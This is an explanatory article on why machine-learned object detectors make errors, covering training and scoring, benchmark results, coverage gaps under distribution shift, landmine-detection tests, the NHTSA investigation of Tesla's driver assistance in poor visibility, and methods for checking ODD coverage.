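# Sources of error in machine-learned object detectors: coverage gaps, rare-case failures, spurious correlations and annotation mistakes

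## How object detectors are trained and scored

An object detector is a program that finds and classifies objects in an image. For each object, it returns a rectangle called a bounding box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and security cameras use object detectors. According to Ultralytics, which publishes the widely used YOLO26 detectors, detection suits tasks that require an object's position but not its exact outline. Engineers train a detector on images in which people have already drawn and labelled the boxes, rather than writing rules for recognising each object. They then score it on other images annotated in the same way. These human annotations are called ground truth, although they can be wrong.

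*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) gives four reasons in its third chapter why detectors built this way make mistakes. The training data may miss some of the conditions in which the detector will work. Learning methods favour common cases and err more often on uncommon ones. A model may rely on a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training images but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Finally, the annotators may have left out a box, misplaced it or given it the wrong class.

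### From image to detections

The first part of a detector, the backbone, is a neural network that converts the image into a grid of feature vectors, with one list of numbers for each small patch. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an image of 640 by 640 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives a grid of 1,600. Later layers turn the grid into candidate boxes, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces how designs for this step have changed. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its edges. One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO series, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes across the whole grid at once, which is much faster. Detection transformers, which descend from the 2020 model DETR, start with a fixed number of slots, or queries, and fill each with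 one candidate. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) trains with 300 queries per image.

Every candidate has a score for each class, and the highest of these normally serves as its confidence. Most candidates are useless. When Robinson and colleagues discarded the 100 queries with the lowest confidence, the accuracy of their smallest model hardly changed. Other candidates are duplicates, since a dense grid tends to produce several boxes around one car. Detectors usually remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the most confident box left. In crowds this can delete correct boxes, because the boxes around two people standing close together may overlap as much as duplicates do. Detection transformers and YOLO26 do not need this step, because their training pairs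 each object with exactly one candidate, so duplicates get low scores.

The detector then discards every candidate whose confidence score falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it discards a candidate pedestrian with a score of 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps the pedestrian, along with any shadows and signposts that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. A detector can therefore miss an object because no candidate covered it or because a candidate covered it but scored too low. Lowering the threshold helps only in the second case.

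### Training

Training adjusts the network's parameters, millions of numbers, in small steps that lower a single quantity, the loss. The loss measures how far the candidates lie from the ground truth, averaged over the training images. Details vary between detectors, but the general form is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_{j}\ell_{\text{cls}}(p_{ij},c_{ij})+\lambda\sum_{j\in M_i}\ell_{\text{box}}(b_{ij},g_{ij})\Big]$$

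Here $N$ is the number of training images and $\theta$ the parameters. For candidate $j$ in image $i$, $p_{ij}$ contains the predicted class probabilities and $c_{ij}$ is the correct class, which is "background" if the candidate matches no annotated object. $M_i$ is the set of candidates that do match one. For these, $b_{ij}$ is the predicted box and $g_{ij}$ the annotated box. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the box loss counts relative to the class loss. A common choice for $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct class. This loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. For $\ell_{\text{box}}$, many detectors use a penalty that grows as the overlap between the predicted and annotated boxes shrinks.

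Before computing the loss, the training program matches candidates to annotated objects, and small objects can be left without a match. Jocher and colleagues describe this problem in earlier YOLO models, where the program considered only grid points inside an object's annotated box. A box narrower than the grid spacing might contain no grid points. The object then matched no candidate, and the model learned nothing from it about class or position, however careful the annotation. YOLO26 changes the rule so that every tiny object gets some candidates.

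Because the loss is an average, each training example normally counts the same. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with safety engineering, where risk is the product of how often a situation occurs and how much harm it can do. The loss automatically reflects frequency through the number of images that show a situation, but it reflects severity only if engineers give some examples extra weight or show them more often. The two fields also have different accuracy targets. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while a safety-critical system calls for something like one error in a billion.

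All four causes on the National Academies' list can produce errors through the formula. Conditions absent from the $N$ images add nothing to the sum, so training doesn't directly teach the model to handle them, and rare cases add little. No term separates an object from its surroundings, so the model can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss. Annotators supply the values of $c_{ij}$ and $g_{ij}$, so the model fits their mistakes along with their correct work.

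### Scoring

To score a detector, engineers need a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The standard rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the annotated box share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and the same error in pixels lowers it much more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose a predicted box is the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. If the object is 100 by 100 pixels, the predicted and true boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, an IoU of 0.82. If the object is 20 by 20 pixels, they share 200 pixels out of 600, an IoU of 0.33. With a required minimum of 0.5, the large box counts as a correct detection, while the small one counts as a false alarm and its object as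 missed.

With that rule in place, every predicted box is either a true positive (TP) or a false positive (FP), and every annotated object without an accepted box is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector found:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

A high confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Suppose the test images contain four cars, and the detector returns five boxes that are, in order of falling confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four boxes, both are 0.75, and the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is the average, over all recall levels from 0 to 1, of the highest precision reached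 at that level or any higher one. In the example, this highest precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range, 0.75 for the next quarter and 0 for the rest, which gives an AP of 0.69.

The usual benchmark is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs with 80 classes of everyday objects. COCO computes AP at ten IoU minimums, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results over the minimums and the classes. A detector that found and named everything but placed every box 10 pixels to the side would score 0.70 on objects of 100 by 100 pixels, because its boxes would have an IoU of 0.82, which passes seven of the ten minimums. On objects of 20 by 20 pixels, it would score zero. COCO also reports AP separately by object size, with small objects below an area of 32 by 32 pixels and large ones above 96 by 96, according to the metrics table in *Comparative analysis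 of deep learning image detection algorithms*. Researchers often multiply AP by 100, so 0.70 becomes 70.

AP leaves out much that matters in use. It gives a missed pedestrian no more weight than a missed teddy bear (both are COCO classes). It covers all confidence thresholds, whereas a detector in a car typically runs at one. Errors in the ground truth also affect AP, because a correct detection of an object that the annotators left unboxed counts as a false positive. AP also requires detections to be ranked by confidence, but some newer models do not supply confidence scores. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a vision-language model, can write its boxes as plain text, and its developers used the area of each box as the confidence score to compute AP for that output.

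### The leading detectors in late 2026

A fixed-class detector can report only the classes its developers chose before training. One trained only on COCO's 80 classes cannot report a wheelchair, because COCO has no such class. An open-vocabulary detector takes the class names as text when it runs. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes one such model, SAM 3, which also outlines each object. Given a short noun phrase, SAM 3 returns every instance of that concept in the image with a confidence score. Each phrase is a separate query, so computing time grows with the number of phrases. Some classes are hard to describe in a few words, such as the new kinds of industrial defect that Jocher and colleagues mention, and some open-vocabulary detectors accept an example image instead.

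The highest COCO scores have barely moved in three years. The public leaderboard ranks detectors by their results on test images whose annotations are hidden. In a copy published by Scylla, a security video analysis company, the company's own ScyllaNet leads with 66.2, from December 2025. The next three entries also round to 66, and two of them date from 2023. On COCO's validation images, whose annotations are public, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 65.6, or 66.1 when the detector combines results from several resolutions of each image. CodeSOTA's record-tracking page, *COCO Benchmark*, listed nothing above ScyllaNet at the start of November 2026.

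*DINOv3* calls performance on the benchmark "mostly saturated", even though the score is only 66 out of 100. The score is this low partly because the measure is strict. ScyllaNet scores 82 when the IoU minimum is 0.5 alone, so many of the missing points reflect boxes that are roughly right but not quite tight enough. Small objects also lower the score, as the top entries reach about 79 on large objects and 50 on small ones.

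The detectors that set these records need a lot of computation. The backbone in *DINOv3* has seven billion parameters, but a car or a robot usually needs results within milliseconds. Robinson and colleagues built the first real-time detector to pass 60. It scores 60.1 at 17 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia T4 processor, and a slower version reaches 61.8. In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported 59.4 at about 2 milliseconds on a faster processor, ahead of the three recent detectors they compared it with. Without an intermediate round of training on Objects365, another large annotated collection, the same network scores only 56.2.

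Open-vocabulary detectors score about as high as the fast fixed-class models, without training on COCO's annotations. *SAM 3* (2025) claimed the best such "zero-shot" result, and *LLMSeg* (2026) lists the published figures: 56.4 for SAM 3, 56.0 for DINO-X and 55.6 for LLMDet-L. *LLMSeg* also reports 68.0 for SAM 3 from its own evaluation. The gap of almost 12 points presumably comes from a difference in procedure, so the higher figure should not be compared with the leaderboard's. The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, because some open-vocabulary detectors have had COCO images in their training data; *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) prints their scores in grey for that reason.

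| Detector | Kind | COCO AP | Small objects | Large objects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScyllaNet | fixed-class | 66.2 | 50 | 79 | Scylla |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | fixed-class | 65.6 | – | – | *DINOv3* |
| RF-DETR 2XL | fixed-class, real-time | 60.1 | 43.2 | 76.2 | Robinson and colleagues |
| GTR-X | fixed-class, real-time | 59.4 | 42.1 | 76.4 | Feng and colleagues |
| YOLO26-X | fixed-class, real-time | 56.9 | 41.3 | 72.7 | Feng and colleagues |
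| SAM 3 | open-vocabulary, zero-shot | 56.4 | – | – | *LLMSeg* |

A good COCO score is weak evidence that a detector will work well on other images. SAM 3 accepts any noun phrase as a prompt, but *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) measured only about 12 AP when it prompted the model with class names on two collections of aerial photographs. Developers can also tune a design to COCO without noticing. Robinson and colleagues trained and tested fixed-class detectors on each of the 100 varied datasets in the Roboflow100-VL benchmark. The large version of D-FINE beats its predecessor, RT-DETR, by 2.2 points on COCO but trails it by 0.1 on those datasets.

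Further training on the target images also helps open-vocabulary detectors. *VL-DINO* (2026) reaches 53.1 on COCO when only its classification layers are trained on COCO's annotations and 57.5 when the whole model is. This training may reduce the advantage of text. When Robinson and colleagues trained the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO on the 100 datasets, it scored 62.3 with real class names and 62.5 with meaningless numbers in their place.

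### Conditions of use, and errors from other sources

Whether a detector is good enough depends on the conditions it has to work in, which engineers specify as the operational design domain (ODD). The standards body SAE, quoted by Abrecht and colleagues, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including limits on place, time of day, environment and type of road. The National Academies give the example of a system for freeways in daylight and good weather. Such a system could check its position by satellite and the weather by camera. But the camera check may also rely on machine learning, in which case it can misjudge whether the car is still inside its ODD.

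Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of images used in training and the mix encountered in use. The National Academies trace it to three origins. The system may enter a part of its operational design domain (ODD) that the training data covered poorly. Its developers may have trained it on simulated scenes, which differ from real ones. Or the mix may change so that rare cases become common, as when a hospital with many military veterans adopts a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Shifts also occur over time. Abrecht and colleagues mention ageing sensors and the arrival of electric scooters, whose riders an older detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

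Some errors come from none of the four causes. The National Academies treat ambiguity in the image as a separate limit on accuracy. A distant object, low light, fog or smoke can leave too little information for anyone to identify what is there, and more or better training images will not restore it. If a careful person can draw the box from the same image, the information was present and the detector is at fault. This test is imprecise because people disagree about faint shapes. When the image is unreadable, the rest of the system has to compensate, for example by slowing the car and moving closer until the camera has a better view.

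Deliberate attacks also differ from ordinary errors, although the result can be the same. An attacker can design stickers that make a vision system misread a sign. The National Academies note that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 percent on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to manipulated images. Abrecht and colleagues describe one detector that misses a stop sign because of a patch in the scene, and another that fails to recognise a sign because its training data contained none like it. The car may fail to stop in both cases, but adding images of the unfamiliar sign to the training data would help only the second detector.

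## Errors in conditions the training data does not cover

Suppose engineers train a detector on a million street photographs, all taken in clear air, and install it in a car that drives into fog. The training loss included no foggy images, so nothing in training favoured parameters that work well in fog. Many different parameter settings fit the clear photographs about equally well but can give very different results on a foggy one. Which setting training produces depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and the order of the images, none of which was chosen with fog in mind.

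A detector can still work in conditions its training data does not cover. Thin mist looks much like clear air, so a detector that finds cars in one will usually find them in the other. The National Academies describe the training data as the specification of a machine-learned component, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. They describe the assumption that lets a detector handle the missing cases as a form of smoothness, in which an input between training examples should get a response between theirs. Drizzle may lie between dry weather and heavy rain if the training images include both. Dense fog lies outside the range of a clear-air dataset, so the assumption cannot be used to predict how the detector will respond to it.

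### The miss rate as a sum over conditions

Divide a detector's use into conditions, such as clear daylight, clear night and fog. Let $q_c$ be the share of all objects that appear in condition $c$, and $e_c$ the share of those objects that the detector misses. The overall miss rate is then

$$E_{\text{use}}=\sum_c q_c\,e_c$$

If 2 percent of objects appear in fog, and a detector misses 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, its overall miss rate is $0.02\times0.60+0.98\times0.05=0.061$, or 6.1 percent. Someone who saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect that the detector misses most objects in fog.

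The average is also a poor guide to what engineers should fix. Fog accounts for a fifth of the misses in the example, but cutting the miss rate elsewhere from 5 to 3.8 percent would improve the average as much as eliminating every miss in fog. If clear-air images are easier to get, a team trying to improve the average will probably not work on fog. The average also holds for only one mix of conditions. In a valley where 20 percent of the objects appear in fog, the same detector would miss 16 percent overall.

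### Why reweighting cannot help

When the mix of training images differs from the mix in use, a standard remedy is to give some images more weight. With $I_c$ as the set of training images from condition $c$, and $L_i$ as the loss on image $i$, the weighted loss is

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c w_c\sum_{i\in I_c}L_i(\theta)$$

To match the mix of conditions in use, engineers set $w_c$ to the condition's share of use divided by its share of the training images. If fog makes up 2 percent of use but only 0.2 percent of the training images (2,000 of the million photographs), each foggy photograph gets a weight of 10. If there are no foggy photographs, the formula divides by zero, and no finite weight can make fog contribute to training. Showing foggy images more often during training also fails because there are none to show.

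With three foggy photographs in the training set, the weight would be finite, at about 6,700, but the detector could achieve a low loss on them by memorising the three scenes. Conditions with only a few examples are a rare-case problem. When a condition has no examples, training longer on the same images or annotating them more carefully doesn't help either. The missing information has to come from another source, such as new images of the condition or an earlier round of training on a broader collection.

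Fog is an example of covariate shift, which Groh (2022) defines in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* as a change in the mix of inputs while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A car in fog is still a car, so the shift does not contradict what the detector has learned. It still causes errors because the detector never learned the correct answers for the new inputs.

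### Kinds of gap

Weather and light are the most obvious sources of gaps. The National Academies give the example of stop signs photographed in ordinary conditions and in much harsher ones, and expect a system trained on the first group to have difficulty with the second. Gaps also arise between countries, because road markings, vegetation and soil differ. A change of camera alters the viewpoint, the distance to objects and how colours appear. Such differences partly explain the drop in SAM 3's score on aerial photographs, mentioned earlier.

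Public datasets can differ in several of these respects even when they show the same sort of scene. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each of four datasets and tested each detector on all four. Two of the datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, consist of street scenes filmed for driving research. The detectors trained on these two did reasonably well on test images from their own datasets, with an AP of 40.2 on Cityscapes and 29.8 on BDD100K. When each was tested on the other's dataset, one scored 27.5 and the other 2.5 (the paper's table and text disagree about which is which).

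Differences in the class names explain little of this. All eight Cityscapes classes are also among BDD100K's ten, and the scores count only classes that both datasets share. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced each predicted class with the closest class name in the target dataset, scores rose by at most 3.6 points in any pairing of the four datasets. The rest comes from a mixture of place, camera, weather and annotation habits, which the experiment cannot separate. People can see much of this difference. When 78 volunteers looked at pairs of images, they judged correctly 84 percent of the time whether both came from the same dataset.

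Gaps can also open after collection, even in a dataset that covered its subject completely at the time. Groh gives the example of a dataset from before 2010 that contains only flip phones, while the images a system receives after 2018 show smartphones.

Kinds of object that are absent from the training data are harder to handle. A fixed-class detector has no correct label for them, and an open-vocabulary detector has one only if someone includes the object's name in the prompt. The National Academies call settings where such objects keep appearing "open worlds", and note that these objects appear even within a system's operational design domain. The system needs to identify an object as new. Its developers then have to collect images of it, retrain the detector and adjust the software that controls the system's response.

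Methods for detecting novel objects are unreliable. The usual method compares a network's internal representation of an object with its representations of known objects. But a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If no training example required the network to distinguish painted cars from real ones, it may represent a car painted on a wall in nearly the same way as a parked car, and the method will not flag the painted car as unusual. The National Academies report that researchers try to reduce the problem by training on data that is as varied as possible, but cannot guarantee that it includes the variation that will matter.

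### Why the test set has the same gaps

Developers commonly collect one body of images and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Each condition then makes up about the same share of both sets, and a condition missing from the training set is also missing from the test set. In the fog example, such a test would give a miss rate of 5 percent, and the 60 percent would not enter the calculation. Collecting ten times as many test images in the same way would only measure the 5 percent more precisely.

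A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the images are divided between training and testing. In an early study, Baur and colleagues trained a detector to find landmines in drone photographs. It reached an accuracy of 99.3 percent on a test set that was only partly separate from the training images, and 71.5 percent on one that was completely separate.

In a well-known case from face analysis, benchmarks concealed a coverage gap. As Groh recounts, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that the most common benchmarks consisted mainly of pictures of people with light skin. They built a more balanced benchmark and used it to test commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Every program had an error rate below 1 percent for light-skinned men, but the rate for dark-skinned women was as high as 35 percent.

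Even a deliberate attempt to reproduce a test set introduces some shift. Researchers closely followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard benchmarks for classifying whole images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent across 67 ImageNet models and 34 CIFAR-10 models. Groh reports that neither chance nor tuning to the old test images appears to explain the fall, which leaves subtle differences between the old and new images as the remaining explanation. These models were classifiers, but detectors learn from photographs collected in much the same way.

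### Tests on altered and unusual images

Researchers measure errors outside the training conditions by altering existing test images or collecting new, unusual ones. *GramLoop* (2026) uses three such collections to test whether an extra processing loop makes a detector built on DINOv3 more robust without changing any of its trained parameters. COCO-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and artificial fog, to COCO's 5,000 validation images at five levels of severity, producing 375,000 images. COCO-P does the same with 17 disturbances modelled on real-world ones. COCO-O contains 6,782 new images from six domains: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos.

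A corrupted image shows the same objects in the same places as the original, so the annotations carry over and any fall in AP must come from the corruption. Researchers can also raise the severity step by step to see where a detector starts to fail. However, a fog filter doesn't change the scene itself, whereas in real fog drivers switch on their headlights and roads are often wet. A simple filter may also not reproduce the way distant objects fade more than near ones. COCO-O avoids this artificiality, but the comparison is less controlled because its images also differ from COCO's in which objects they show and how large those objects are.

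Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, ran three detectors on COCO-O without training them on any of its images. They used versions that process each image several times with random parts of the network switched off, so that disagreement between the runs can indicate uncertainty. These versions score lower than usual even on ordinary photographs. Faster R-CNN, for example, gets 27.0 on COCO here, compared with 37.6 in the tests by Chakraborty and colleagues. The changes between columns are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

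| Detector (AP) | COCO | Weather | Painting | Handmade | Cartoon | Sketch | Tattoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 49.9 | 41.3 | 38.2 | 26.1 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| RT-DETRx | 44.9 | 39.3 | 41.4 | 28.4 | 22.6 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

All three detectors lose around 70 percent or more of their AP on tattoos. Most uses, such as driving, rarely involve tattoos, so the weather results matter more for them. On the weather images, RT-DETRx loses an eighth of its AP, YOLOv8x a sixth and Faster R-CNN more than a third. COCO's training photographs probably include some rain and snow, in which case these images test conditions with little training coverage rather than no coverage.

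### Landmine detectors at new sites

None of those three detectors is recent. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared a broader range of detectors, including newer designs, on finding landmines lying on the surface. They trained 35 detectors from nine families on 22,756 video frames from Italy, which show dummy or disarmed mines of two types on grass and gravel. They tested them all on 3,743 other Italian frames and on 4,436 frames from the United States. All the detectors had previously been trained on large general image collections, and none was trained on the American frames.

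Every detector did worse in the United States, but some dropped much more than others. The table shows selected results, with AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AP, Italy | AP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 90.8 | 47.0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| YOLO26-X | 90.2 | 47.7 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| RF-DETR-L | 88.0 | 79.9 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
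| YOLOv8-S | 87.9 | 39.9 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5 | 74.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| RT-DETR-X | 78.8 | 18.7 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| D-FINE-X | 77.9 | 44.9 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

RF-DETR-L and YOLOv8-S were trained on the same mine images and scored almost the same in Italy, but RF-DETR-L scored twice as high in the United States. Testing only in Italy, under conditions familiar from training, would not have revealed this difference. A demining organisation that relied on the Italian results would choose YOLOv12-S, which misses 60 percent of the mines at the American sites. RF-DETR-L misses about a third there, still far too many to declare a field safe based on its results alone. Lekhak and colleagues recommend such detectors only as an aid to human surveyors.

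It is unclear why the detectors differ. Larger networks were not consistently more robust than smaller ones of the same family. RF-DETR has an obvious advantage in its DINOv2 backbone, which learned from unannotated images, but Faster R-CNN comes second without it. A design's robustness also seems to vary with the conditions. On COCO-O's weather images, RT-DETR kept the largest share of its AP and Faster R-CNN the smallest, but at the American mine sites Faster R-CNN kept 86 percent and RT-DETR-X only 24 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in their training and in how strictly they measure AP, but the reversal is large enough to make it risky to apply a robustness ranking from one kind of shift to another.

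Lekhak and colleagues also caution that they cannot attribute the losses to place alone. The terrain, plants, light, camera angle, and the colour and apparent size of the mines all differed between Italy and the United States. They suggest building test sets that vary one condition at a time. The confidence thresholds may account for part of the fall in recall, since the researchers set each detector's threshold to suit Italian validation images. Lower thresholds might recover some of the missed mines.

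### Confidence that stays high

An operator could live with such failures more easily if the detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy. A car could then slow down, or a surveyor could check the area by hand. Müller and colleagues tested for this by computing the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, a measure of how undecided a detector is about the objects it reports. For Faster R-CNN they used the standard form,

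$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is 0 when the detector is certain of one class and 1 when it is split evenly between two. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx judge each class separately, as a yes-or-no question, so for them Müller and colleagues computed the entropy of each of the 80 answers and took the average.

Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 on ordinary COCO images to 1.57 on tattoos. Entropy rose by a third for RT-DETRx and by 22 percent for YOLOv8x, although both lost more than two thirds of their AP. On COCO-O's weather images, RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its AP while its entropy rose by less than 1 percent, so an alarm triggered by high entropy would hardly have responded.

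The measure itself may cause some of this flatness. If only one of the 80 classes has a probability well above zero, the average cannot exceed 1/80, or 0.0125. YOLOv8x starts at 0.0092 and reaches 0.0112 on tattoos, so it had little room to rise. RT-DETRx has values around 0.1, far below the maximum of 1, so its weak response is better evidence of overconfidence.

There is a more basic problem with using confidence as a warning. Müller and colleagues, like most users of detectors, discard low-scoring boxes before computing anything else, so their entropy describes only the objects that the detector reported. A missed object leaves no box and therefore no confidence score. In the landmine study, D-FINE-X found 76 percent of the mines in Italy and 36 percent in the United States, but its precision rose from 0.91 to 0.98. Anyone watching its output at the American sites would have seen boxes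 that were nearly all correct. (The rise itself may be partly an effect of the test images: about 80 percent of the American frames contain a mine, against 27 percent of the Italian ones, which leaves fewer empty scenes for false alarms.)

Another approach is to check the image instead of judging whether each box is right. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each new image with a stored reference for clean COCO images and flags those that look degraded. The monitor learns from artificially degraded images, and its developers tested it on corruptions that were not in its training. This is a sensible precaution, because a learned monitor can have coverage gaps of its own.

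### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

A federal investigation in the United States focuses on a monitor with a similar purpose. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires an attentive driver. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. In October 2024 the country's road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility.

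The evaluation ended on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to recognise conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

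In March NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible connection. In July the agency sent Tesla a detailed list of questions. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the engineering analysis as still in progress and put its scope at about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation.

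None of this establishes that gaps in training data caused the crashes. The defect alleged in NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. That is separate from why the system missed the vehicles ahead, which has at least two possible explanations. Glare or dust may have completely hidden a vehicle from the camera. Or the vehicle may have been visible in the image, but the system missed it because it had been trained on too few similar images.

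Some details support the first answer. Tesla has said publicly that "direct photon counting", a new way of reading the camera sensor, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Both concern the information that reaches the software, not the examples it learned from. They don't rule out a coverage gap, though, and the two causes may well have acted together. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the monitoring software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

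The information NHTSA requests in the letter could help settle the matter. It includes the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects, given separately for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also includes video of the crashes, which would show whether a person can pick out the vehicle ahead in the camera's own frames. If so, the fault lies in the software, though not necessarily in its training data. How often such failures happen will be harder to establish, because the mileage figures NHTSA requested are broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. Tesla has also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported.

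## Measuring and closing gaps in coverage

Engineers can look for coverage gaps before a system goes into use. They describe the operational design domain (ODD) by a list of parameters, such as weather, time of day and type of road, and divide each parameter into a few values. Each combination of values, such as fog at night on a motorway, is a cell. They count the images in every cell and collect more for the empty ones. They can check test data the same way, because an empty cell there means nobody has measured the detector's miss rate in those conditions.

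The result depends heavily on how they define the cells. If "rain" is a single value, the cell counts as covered even when every rainy image shows drizzle, but with ten grades of rain, there are soon more cells than anyone can fill. Someone also has to record the weather, light and type of road for every image, since the boxes and class names used in training do not include them.

### A full check on a collision-avoidance system

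Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) carried out such a check at the German Aerospace Center in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They checked VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Its inputs are five numbers and no images: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The researchers divided these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 values, which gives 55,296,000 cells. They then reduced the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed (constant in their simulations) to a single value each, which left 192,000 cells.

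Next they removed cells that cannot lead to a near-collision, which they defined as a vertical distance below 100 feet. The aircraft can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 533 feet in ten seconds. An altitude difference of more than 633 feet is therefore safe ten seconds before the closest point. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 cells.

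The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these filled only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6 percent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so a low figure was to be expected. It still shows that a large dataset can have poor coverage. The program also lists the 74,415 empty cells, and engineers can turn each into a new simulation.

Image data is harder to check and to complete. Simple physics rules out few combinations of weather, road and traffic, and photographers cannot produce a scene such as a cyclist in dense fog at dusk on demand. The parameters in VerticalCAS are also the network's actual inputs, whereas "fog" is only a person's summary of an image with a million or more pixels.

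### Covering pairs of values

Suppose the engineers describe an ODD by eight parameters with four values each. The number of full combinations, and the number of pairs of values from two different parameters, are

$$4^8=65{,}536\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{8}{2}\times4^2=28\times16=448$$

Covering only the pairs takes far fewer images. Each image has one value for every parameter, so it covers 28 pairs, and 32 well-chosen images can cover all 448.

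Pairwise coverage guarantees that every two values occur together in at least one image. If a wet road and low sun together are enough to make a detector fail, at least one image will show the problem. A failure that requires three values, such as night, rain and dark clothing, can go undetected, because 32 images with 56 triples each cover at most half of the 3,584 possible triples. One image per pair is also very little evidence, since a detector that misses half of all pedestrians under some pair of conditions has an even chance of finding the one in the image.

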